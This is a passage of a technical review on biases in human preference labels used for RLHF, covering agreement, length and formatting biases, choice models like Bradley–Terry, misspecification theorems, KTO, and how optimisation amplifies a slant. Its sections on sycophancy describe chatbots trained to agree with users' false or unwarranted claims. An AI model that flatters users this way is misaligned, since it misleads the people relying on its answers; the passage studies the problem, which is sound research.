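In many conversations, agreeing with the user is the correct response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to identify users' claims, assess whether each was valid, and grade how far each answer endorsed it. On 398 test examples, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, for which people in five countries chose among four answers.

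| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The gap is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer was chosen 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

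In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, so much of it may be harmless. In Arena, it was strongest where agreement was least justified. As the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the gap also grew in Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but shrank in HH-RLHF, from 12.5 to 2.9. One possible explanation is that Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas HH-RLHF workers had to imagine they had written the request. Someone who has described a real quarrel may want support more than someone imagining one. But the datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions, which could also explain the contrast. In addition, a language model classified the moral claims as invalid, and people may disagree with its classifications.

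These gaps are not adjusted for other differences between the answers, so the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways. Raters seem to prefer unwarranted agreement in some datasets but not in others. The preference is modest in most single comparisons, though training can enlarge it.

### Length, layout and familiar wording

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared chosen and rejected answers in 14 common preference datasets and found the chosen answers were generally longer. A preference for length can account for much of what a model learns. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in the three settings they tested.

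A raw comparison of lengths does not control for quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation with evidence is usually longer than a vague one, and that some users ask for a long answer. Chosen answers are also not always longer than rejected ones. In the Alpaca experiment, where answers were short, the two had the same average length.

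Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features other than length that predict which answer is chosen. Earlier auditors had to guess which features might matter, but this team used software to find them in seven datasets. The software turned both answers in a pair into lists of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and learned to describe each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model then put each feature into words, and the team kept the descriptions that matched the feature in new pairs. Finally, the team measured how well each feature predicted the choice between two answers of equal length. The table gives some of the results.

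| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | Arena | +19 points |
| Refuses the request | Arena | −31 points |
| Helps with violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | −14 points |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 points |
| Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 points |
| Gives concrete steps, not advice on mindset | Community Alignment | +17 points |
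| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 points |

Each change is the difference between how often an answer wins when it has more of the feature and how often it wins when the other answer has more. A change of 19 points means that formatted answers win roughly 60% of the time and plainer ones 40%. Structured layout predicted which answer people chose across the datasets, not just in Arena. The results for uncertain and definitive answers fit the experiment in which raters overlooked errors in assertive text.

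The team controlled for word count, so the preference for formatting is not a side effect of length, but they did not control for quality. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, and because Arena usually compares different models, the one that formats well may also be better in other ways. The team also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the figures mostly describe choices where accuracy is hard to check or irrelevant.

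Movva and colleagues stress that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. They add that a reward model can learn a feature either way. If voters prefer a model because it is better informed, and that model also happens to use bullet points, a reward model trained on their votes can learn to reward bullet points.

A stronger test changes one feature of an answer and leaves the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses answers altered this way, along with 2,500 ordinary training examples, to compare which answers people prefer with which ones reward models have learned to score higher.

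There is little evidence on whether an answer's opening words sway human raters. *compar:IA* (2026), an account of a French government site where people compare chatbots, lists "prefix bias", a disproportionate influence of the early parts of an answer, among the known problems of preference data, but gives no estimate of its size. The study it cites, by Kumar and colleagues, tested reward models, not human raters. The effect is plausible in people, since a rater in a hurry may decide after the first paragraph. *compar:IA* also warns that people may take a faster answer to be more fluent or reliable, in which case the speed of a company's servers could affect the labels.

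Raters may also favour text that feels familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias and report finding it in existing preference datasets. They argue that it is one of the main reasons a chatbot's answers become so alike after training. The idea draws on an old finding in psychology that people tend to like things they have met before or can take in easily.

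A language model can measure familiarity by the probability p that it gives to a text. The bias then adds a term to the reward gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{difference in quality} + \alpha\,[\log p(A) - \log p(B)]$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the model finds one of them ten times as probable as the other. If α were 0.1, the familiar joke would have a lead of 0.23 and win 56% of comparisons. (The value of α is invented for the example.)

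Estimating α requires a separate measure of quality, but quality is hard to distinguish from familiarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective. When developers make a model pick less likely words, its writing becomes more incoherent and only slightly more novel. Very predictable text also tends to be poor. Some of the apparent preference for familiar text may therefore be a preference for coherent text.

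### An easy question in place of a hard one

When a proper check would take too long, raters rely on quick signs of quality such as length, layout, familiarity and agreement with the user. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing, which they called attribute substitution. A rater asked whether an answer is true may instead judge whether it sounds right. Raters may also judge thoroughness by length, and the quality of reasoning by how easy the answer is to read.

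Vague instructions probably make substitution more common. *Bridging the Gap* says they can lead people to evaluate a slightly different task from the one the developer intended, so the labels look biased even if people judged that other task well. It also warns that all the raters of an item can be wrong together. If everyone substitutes the same easy question, the raters will mostly agree and the usual quality checks will not detect the problem.

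If substitution explains these preferences, its effect should grow as the hard question gets harder. Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence on this from an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five paid workers without internet access chose between a reply that explained the user's mistake and a convincing reply that agreed with it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for hard misconceptions, such as the sun being yellow when seen from space, than for easy ones, such as climate change being a hoax.

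The workers were not the users who had stated the false belief, so the agreeable reply did not flatter them. They may have judged how persuasive each reply was instead of whether it was true. Guessing on the hard items would also weaken the preference for true replies, but it would not push the share choosing them below 50%. A clear majority for the false reply would therefore be better evidence of this substitution than a weaker preference for the true one.

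### When raters want different things

Some of the preferences in these audits need not be errors. An Arena voter who marks down a refusal probably understood it and wanted an answer, whereas workers in HH-RLHF preferred models that refused violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix such datasets, which gives the reward model contradictory labels that more careful rating would not reconcile.

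Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to study disagreement of this kind. They told raters to apply their own values, and chose requests on which people were likely to differ. Ratings varied most for requests of medium to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature on self-harm mentions most often. Ratings also varied with raters' traits, which would not happen if the disagreement were purely random error. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

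The traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never explain much, because most of the variation is between requests rather than between people. They also found that safety models predicted harm scores better when adapted to the individual rater, so some of the differences between people are consistent enough for a model to learn.

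But a link between raters' traits and their ratings does not prove that raters hold different values. More educated raters may know that some dangerous-sounding information is available in any library. Others may use the top of the scale more freely.

Repeated judgements would separate lasting differences from random error. If V(same) is the variance of the difference between one person's two scores for an item, and V(different) is the variance of the difference between two people's scores for it, then

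$$\text{share of disagreement that is stable} = 1 - \frac{V(\text{same})}{V(\text{different})}$$

If these variances were 500 and 800, for example, 37.5% of the disagreement would come from lasting differences between people, and the rest from people failing to repeat their own scores. The most widely used preference datasets don't include the repeated scores needed for this calculation. Even a lasting difference may only mean that two people interpret the word "harmful" differently, which a researcher can only find out by asking them.

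How to treat a lasting difference between raters depends on what they disagree about. If two raters disagree about whether antibiotics cure colds, one of them is wrong, however consistent both are. If they disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss methods of self-harm with a researcher, both may know the same facts but weigh them differently. If one scores the request 10 and the other 90, the average of 50 represents neither view. Preferences about style can be of either kind, even when the preference labels are identical. One rater may pick bullet points because they are easier to skim, which is a matter of taste, while another may pick them by mistake because they make a wrong answer look well researched.

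## Mathematical models of a fallible judge

The same label can come from good judgement or from a mistake, so a learning algorithm needs a model of how people choose in order to infer what they value from their labels. Errors in that model carry over into the learned reward. Nearly all reward models assume that people usually pick the better option, and that they make fewer mistakes as the difference in reward between the options grows.

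### Deriving the choice formula

The Bradley–Terry formula expresses this assumption for pairs of answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive a general version of the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Let r_i be the reward of option i and p_i the chance that the judge picks it. They assume only that the judge's average reward, Σ p_i r_i, falls short of the highest available reward by some amount ε.

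Many ways of choosing have the same shortfall. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each row of this table has an average reward of 1.575, and so a shortfall of 0.425.

| Way of choosing | Best | Middle | Worst | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the middle option | 78.8% | 0% | 21.2% | 0.75 bits |
| Never the worst option | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0% | 0.98 bits |
| As random as possible | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.20 bits |

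Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when every option is equally likely. Jeon and colleagues take the row with the most entropy, because an observer who picked a less random row would be assuming a pattern without evidence. For example, an observer who knows only the shortfall has no reason to think the judge never picks the middle option.

To find the most random choice in general, maximise −Σ p_i log p_i while keeping the average reward fixed and making the probabilities add up to 1. Calculus handles each condition with a multiplier, here β and μ, and the maximum is where

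$$-\log p_i - 1 + \beta r_i + \mu = 0 \quad\text{for every option } i$$

The logarithm of each probability is therefore a constant plus β times the reward, which gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}}$$

The multiplier β is the rationality coefficient. A smaller shortfall means a larger β. In the last row of the table, each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by e (about 2.72), so β is 1. With only two options, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by β. The next table gives the chance that a judge picks the better of two answers.

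| β | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse answer. Only the product of β and the gap affects the choices, so a judge with a β of 2 facing a gap of 1 behaves the same as one with a β of 1 facing a gap of 2. When developers fit a reward model to choices alone, setting β to 1 only fixes the units of the reward. The setting matters when they pool raters of different reliability, or when something else fixes the scale of the reward.

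Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and the formula are equivalent, but this is true only of their simplified version of satisficing, which keeps the average shortfall and drops Simon's rule of stopping at the first acceptable option. Under that rule, a rater who reads from left to right will always pick the left answer when both are acceptable. The formula cannot represent this order effect. The derivation gives a sensible default when nothing is known about a judge's habits, but psychologists already know a good deal about them.

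### What the formula leaves out

The formula allows any number of mistakes, but as long as β is positive, the better option is always the more likely choice. It also gives each answer a single reward, regardless of where the answer appears or what the rater has just seen. If raters pick answer A 60% of the time when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right, the formula still uses one probability for both layouts. With equal numbers of labels from each layout, the fitted probability is 50%, and the model omits the effect of position.

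An anchor on the rating screen disappears in the same way, unless it always favours the same answer, in which case the formula counts its effect as part of that answer's reward. When the framing is in the answer itself, the formula treats the favoured wording as the better answer, because it can't represent people who value two wordings equally but still tend to pick one.

Circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, don't fit on a single reward scale. Even for a judge who ranks A above B and B above C, the formula fixes how strongly the judge prefers A to C. For example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time.

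The formula also treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A model that is given the commuter's goal of the shortest walk, and applies the formula to each day separately, still predicts route B with high confidence for the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole habits instead of single choices, so the four days on route A count as evidence of a habit. In a cooperative cooking game, their model predicted real players' actions far better than the usual formula did, and about as well as a model trained to imitate people on much more data.

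In the cooking game, the goal was known in advance, but a reward model has to learn the goal from choices that also reflect the rater's habits. If a rater habitually picks the longer answer, the model will learn to give long answers a higher reward, as if length were part of the goal.

Lindner and El-Assady object that the usual models are also static and impersonal, whereas feedback depends on who gives it and where, and changes as people learn. Pairwise labels are poorly suited to building a more personal model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of the theory, cites a proof that choices between pairs cannot reveal which types of rater produced them, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. For example, if half the raters rank three answers A > B > C and the other half C > B > A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B > A > C and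 the other half C > A > B, or if everyone clicks at random. Full rankings would distinguish these cases, because B never comes first in the first case but comes first half the time in the second.

### Several explanations for the same choices

Adding the missing biases to the formula raises a harder problem, which is how to tell a person's biases from their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (everything that turns wants into actions, including biases). An observer sees only the actions, which are compatible with any reward unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

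A small example needs only the choice formula and one extra term, s, for a pull towards the left side of the screen:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)] \,+\, s)}}$$

The position term is added when A is on the left and subtracted when A is on the right. A developer always puts A on the left, and a rater picks it 73 times in 100.

| Explanation | r(A) − r(B) | β | s | A picked on the left | A picked on the right |
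|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes A and chooses fairly well | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Likes B and chooses badly | −1 | −1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Indifferent, favours the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

A rater who picks option A, shown on the left, 73% of the time may like A, may like B but tend to pick the option they like less, or may favour the left. All three explanations fit the labels perfectly. If the developer swaps the sides and A's share falls to 27%, the rater was favouring the left. If it stays at 73%, one of the first two explanations is right, but no number of further comparisons will show which. The parameter β describes how strongly a rater's preferences guide their choices. The developer has to assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to pick what they want. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption, but the developer cannot learn from the labels whether it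 is true.

Other ways of breaking the tie need assumptions too. A developer could test the rater on a pair where one answer is gibberish, but would have to assume that the rater prefers sense to gibberish. The developer could also ask the rater what they prefer, but would have to assume that the rater's report is less muddled than their choice. In choice-blindness experiments, however, people often gave fluent reasons for choices they had not made.

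In practice, the biases that cause trouble are those tied to an answer's content. If raters pick the longer of two answers 73% of the time, the value of its extra detail and the raters' bias towards length add up to 1 on the reward scale. The value could be 1 and the bias 0, or the reverse. The extra text could even make the answer worse, with a value of −1 and a bias of 2. Swapping the answers' positions does not separate value from bias, because the length moves with the answer. A developer could pad an answer with empty sentences and measure how much more often raters pick it, assuming that empty sentences have no value. Or the developer could give raters an hour to check both answers, assuming that their later choice shows what they really value. Each assumption sets a standard for what counts as a distorted judgement, and that standard cannot be derived from the labels.

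Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this method fails for inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person chooses). Reversing the sign of both adds only a few characters, so "likes A and chooses well" and "likes B and chooses badly" are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler than any sensible one. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that the person always wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. Reversing both signs in that explanation gives a third, that the person hates everything they do and always fails to avoid it.

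A sensible explanation is long because it has to include the size of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their choices would have to include why the anchor seemed to affect what they would pay for chocolate more than for wine, and how strongly it affected each person.

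The two researchers acknowledge that this part of the argument is qualitative, and the rest depends on a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Neither limitation weakens the conclusion much, because a language designed to make the right answer short would have the missing assumptions built in.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help show what that person wants. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls either way, but her calculations differ, and anyone who could read them would know what she wanted. Developers can't read a rater's thoughts,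 but they can record how long a rater spends on each answer or whether the rater opens a source, though they would still have to decide what such behaviour means.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result makes the problem hopeless. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe. The practical question is how much worse a reward model becomes when its assumptions are wrong.

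### What a wrong model costs in simulations

Researchers usually study fallible judges using simulated people, because they then know the true reward. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), simulated people moved around small artificial worlds, and a learner tried to infer their rewards from their actions. The researchers gave these people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an inflated sense of control, and varied the strength of each.

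When the learner knew the bias, it often learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. Given enough data, this happened at one or more strengths of every type of bias except one modelled on prospect theory. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever speed they preferred. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. After watching the short-sighted driver, the learner typically gave the true preference, one of four possibilities, a probability of 50%. After watching the far-sighted driver, it typically gave the true preference only 25%, the same as a random guess.

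Reward models depend on raters' mistakes to estimate how much better one answer is than another. If a perfect judge always picks answer A, their choices show that A is better, but not whether it scores 0.1 or 10 points higher. If a judge picks A 73% of the time and follows the logistic formula with a β of 1, their choices show that A scores 1 point higher.

The benefit disappears when the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every bias as random error, as the choice formula does, and its conclusions became much worse. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off, the learner concludes that they don't much want the larger one. Sometimes the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. But in many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had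 its strength wrong still did better than one that assumed random error.

Few developers know which biases their raters have, so a simpler option is to keep the formula and adjust β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tried this in similar simulated worlds. They first had each simulated person act on rewards that the learner already knew, and estimated β from the results. The learner then used this estimate to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

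Estimating β gave better results than using a default of 1 when people were short-sighted or attended only to the most intense moments. It made no difference when they were optimistic or pessimistic. For short-sighted people, the best β was about the same whatever the reward, so an estimate from known rewards also worked for unknown ones. For optimistic people, the best β changed with the reward. Even where the estimate helped, the learner often did much worse than one with an exact model of the bias.

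Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an answer that is worse by 2. Under the true reward, a learner that assumes a β of 1 gives this slip a 12% probability. A learner that assumes a β of 3 gives it only 0.25%, so a single slip almost rules out the true reward. With an assumed β of 0.3, the probability is 35%, and the learner draws only weak conclusions from the choice. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise researchers to err on the low side.

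This advice applies less directly to chatbots. Ghosal and colleagues' learner chose among 1,000 fixed candidate rewards, so a low β made it less certain. An ordinary reward model can rescale its scores, so if developers halve the assumed β for all raters, the gaps between scores double.

Adjusting β also cannot correct a bias that outweighs quality. Suppose raters like length so much that they usually pick a long answer over a better short one. A developer who knew the true gap in quality and looked for the best non-negative β would get 0, and the learner would ignore the labels. Ignoring them is better than learning the wrong ranking, but it gives the learner no information about which answer is better.

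Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who guided a character through a small grid with unreliable controls and compared pairs of routes. Estimating β helped when the learner relied on their clumsy demonstrations. It made little difference when the learner relied on their comparisons, which were almost perfect. Comparing two routes across a grid is much easier than comparing two essays on tenancy law, so the result is weak evidence that β is unimportant for raters.

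### Why the theorems seem to disagree

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines how far a judge can depart from the assumed model before the learned reward becomes misleading. It considers a learner with unlimited data that applies the choice formula to someone who may not follow it. The paper proves that the learner will identify the best behaviour exactly when the person chooses the best action in each situation more often than any other, which allows for many kinds of error. But the learner will rank all behaviours correctly only if the person does follow the formula, though β may differ from the value the learner assumes.

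For example, a person choosing among options with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 might pick them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The learner correctly ranks the first option highest but places the worst option above the middle one. Skalse and Abate also prove that a learner which assumes perfect choices tolerates no departure from that assumption, and that assuming the wrong degree of short-sightedness removes the guarantee for all the standard models.

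Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one alarming theorem and one reassuring one. The alarming theorem covers people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. It shows that even when the assumed model is arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour, the learned reward can be badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs such a person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions the learner observed, and real biases are unlikely to match a dataset so closely.

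The reassuring theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the model of the person}$$

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and c measures how sharply the choices depend on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

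Hong and colleagues checked this with simulated biases and with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the learner's model more like these players, its estimate of where they wanted to land steadily improved.

The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they define failure differently. If the true rewards of two answers are 1.00 and 0.98 and a learner swaps them, Hong and colleagues would record a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate would record a failure to find the best answer. If one answer leads by 4 and the learner thinks it leads by 0.1, Hong and colleagues would record a large error, but Skalse and Abate would record no failure because the learner still picks the best answer. Skalse and Abate also require a guarantee for every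 possible reward, whereas the reassuring theorem describes the average over datasets.

The reassuring theorem is compatible with the poor results in Chan and colleagues' simulations. It limits the error in the learned reward in proportion to the error in the model of the person, and treating a strongly short-sighted person as a random one is a large error. No such limit exists for the behaviour of a system trained on that reward because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some environments magnify a small disagreement about rewards.

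Both papers deal with people who act, whereas raters compare pairs of answers, which adds a complication. Suppose A is a thorough answer, B is a lively one, and C is a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Raters find A hard to compare with either of the others and pick it 51% of the time. Between B and C, the mistake is obvious, and 99% pick B. Most raters therefore pick the better answer in every pair. But if each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B a reward of 1.47, A 0.78 and C 0. It ranks B above A and predicts that B will win two thirds of their comparisons, because B beats C so often.

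*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains a related proof that uses four answers, two of one kind and two of another. On average, the log-odds of the raters' choices favour the first kind, but the fitted rewards for that kind are lower. The average is positive because of one pair, in which an answer of the first kind wins 98% of the time. A developer who measures a bias directly from the labels may therefore be wrong about its direction in the reward model.

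Departures from the formula may also make labels less informative. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), if developers draw pairs at random, any misfit makes the number of comparisons they need grow as n² rather than n log n, where n is the number of answers. For 500 answers, that is about 250,000 rather than 3,100, leaving aside other factors. For the lower figure to apply, the formula would have to match the true choice probabilities to within about 0.00002, but the misfit is about 0.08 in an example with typical agreement between raters. The practical effect is probably smaller than this suggests, because a reward model processes the text and can apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* also notes that the result does not make RLHF useless.

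### Training objectives with a bias built in

Instead of treating bias as an error in the labels, some researchers build a known bias into the quantity that training maximises. The best-known example is KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. It uses prospect theory, with which Tversky and Kahneman had explained the disease problem. In 1992 they summarised people's choices between gambles with the formula

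$$v = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{for a gain} \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{for a loss} \end{cases}$$

where z is the outcome and z₀ the reference point. A gain of $100 has a value of 58 and a loss of $100 a value of −129, so the loss counts for more than twice as much. A gain of $200 has a value of 106, which is less than twice 58.

KTO needs no comparisons. Each label marks a single answer as good or bad. In place of money, KTO uses the logarithm of how much more likely the chatbot has become to give that answer than the starting model was. The reference point is the average of this quantity over the chatbot's own answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues found the power of 0.88 numerically unstable in training, so they replaced it with the S-shaped logistic curve. For an answer marked good, the value is

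$$v = \lambda\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(r - z_0)}}$$

and for one marked bad, r and z₀ change places. Good and bad answers can have different weights λ, which allows for loss aversion. The paper writes k as β, but it controls how quickly the curve levels off and has nothing to do with how reliable the rater is.

Because the curve is steepest at the reference point, a label has the most influence on answers near that point. With k at 1, a label has less than a fifth as much influence on an answer 3 units away as on one at the reference point. So if a careless rater marks a terrible answer as good when the chatbot has already become very unlikely to give it, the label does little harm.

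Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation in models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They made KTO's training data by splitting each comparison into one good answer and one bad one. KTO still matched direct preference optimisation when they removed up to 90% of the good answers. They argue that other successful methods already resemble prospect theory, including direct preference optimisation and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. In their tests, two methods that resemble prospect theory did at least as well as two that don't at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards. This is weak evidence that the resemblance explains the success, because they compared only four methods, which differ in many other ways.

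KTO's link with psychology is looser than its name suggests. Tversky and Kahneman measured how people feel about winning and losing money. KTO applies the same kind of curve to changes in a chatbot's probabilities, which raters never see. Its good results show that the curve is useful for training, not that raters are loss-averse about answers. KTO also does not correct wrong labels. If raters mark a confident falsehood as good, KTO, like other methods, makes the chatbot more likely to repeat it.

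Prospect theory also holds that people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this out of KTO, arguing that people do not see the full range of answers a chatbot might give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with the KTO paper, puts it back. It argues that PPO's limit on each update, which engineers introduced to keep training stable, also mimics how people distort probabilities. Liu and colleagues added such a distortion to several training methods. Using data collected in advance, the altered methods matched versions that keep generating new answers during training, and ran up to six times faster. They did so even on tasks where a program checks the answer and no human perception is involved, so the benefit may come from steadier training rather than a better model of people.

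## How training enlarges a slant in the labels

If raters slightly favour the wrong kind of answer, training can make the chatbot give it habitually. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either correct it or agree. The correct answer is better by 0.5 on the reward scale, but the raters' bias towards agreement adds 1.0 to the agreeing answer, which therefore leads by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time, and a reward model that fits their labels perfectly scores it 0.5 higher.

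Reinforcement learning then moves the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. If training runs to its ideal end point, the probability of an answer y becomes

$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)}}{Z}$$

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for that answer, r(y) is its reward, η is the optimisation strength, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the untrained chatbot agrees 30% of the time, the odds of agreement are 0.43 to 1. At η = 4, training multiplies these odds by e² (about 7.4), which makes them 3.2 to 1, or 76%.

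| Optimisation strength η | Agreement, labels with the pull | Agreement, labels without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |
| 8 | 96% | 1% |

The chatbot can agree far more often than the raters chose agreement, because it is trained to get high scores, not to reproduce the raters' 62–38 split.

A pull of 1.0 is larger than the audits suggest. In the HH-RLHF labels, where agreement with the user was among the strongest features, no single feature was worth more than about 0.24. A pull of that size does most harm when raters can hardly tell which answer is right. At η = 4, it would still raise agreement from 30% to 53% if raters saw no difference in quality between the two answers, but agreement would fall from 30% to 13% if they noticed that the correct answer was better by 0.5.

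Even a very small slant grows in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to their invented example of strained raters, where the slant added only 0.12 to the reward for comforting answers. At η = 10, that slant would take a chatbot from giving comforting answers half the time to giving them 77% of the time. They also calculate that a large workforce helps little when raters share their working conditions. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the slant harder to measure but does not change its size.

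### The general result

Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{change in the behaviour} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g(y),\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}\big)}{Z}$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have a larger weight e^{ηr} than the others. In the example, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1), or 1.34, and Z is 2.92. The change is 0.46, which takes agreement from 30% to 76%.

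The starting model matters too, as the product 0.3 × 0.7 shows. If the model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the amplification, but this holds only for moderate training. A chatbot that initially agrees with false beliefs 1% of the time reaches 7% at η = 4 and 36% at η = 8.

Weak training makes the kind of answer with the higher average reward more common, but with strong training a few answers with very high rewards can decide the result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 5% are superb, with a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average, and at η = 1 its share rises from 30% to 37%. At η = 2 its share falls to 13%, because the superb corrections now make up most of the answers. The reverse can also happen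 if a rare kind of flattery scores higher than anything else. A developer who tests a lightly trained chatbot may therefore misjudge what further training will do.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, but uses an answer's rank instead of the size of its reward. If agreeing answers always score higher and make up 30% of the draws, the best of four answers agrees unless all four are corrections. The probability of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴, which also happens to be 76%. This probability would be the same if the agreeing answers scored higher by 0.01 instead of 0.5.

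### When a majority for agreement is not enough

The average gap in learned reward between agreeing answers and corrections depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, as well as how often. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer, taken over all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction. The learned reward may therefore favour corrections on average even if raters usually prefer agreement.

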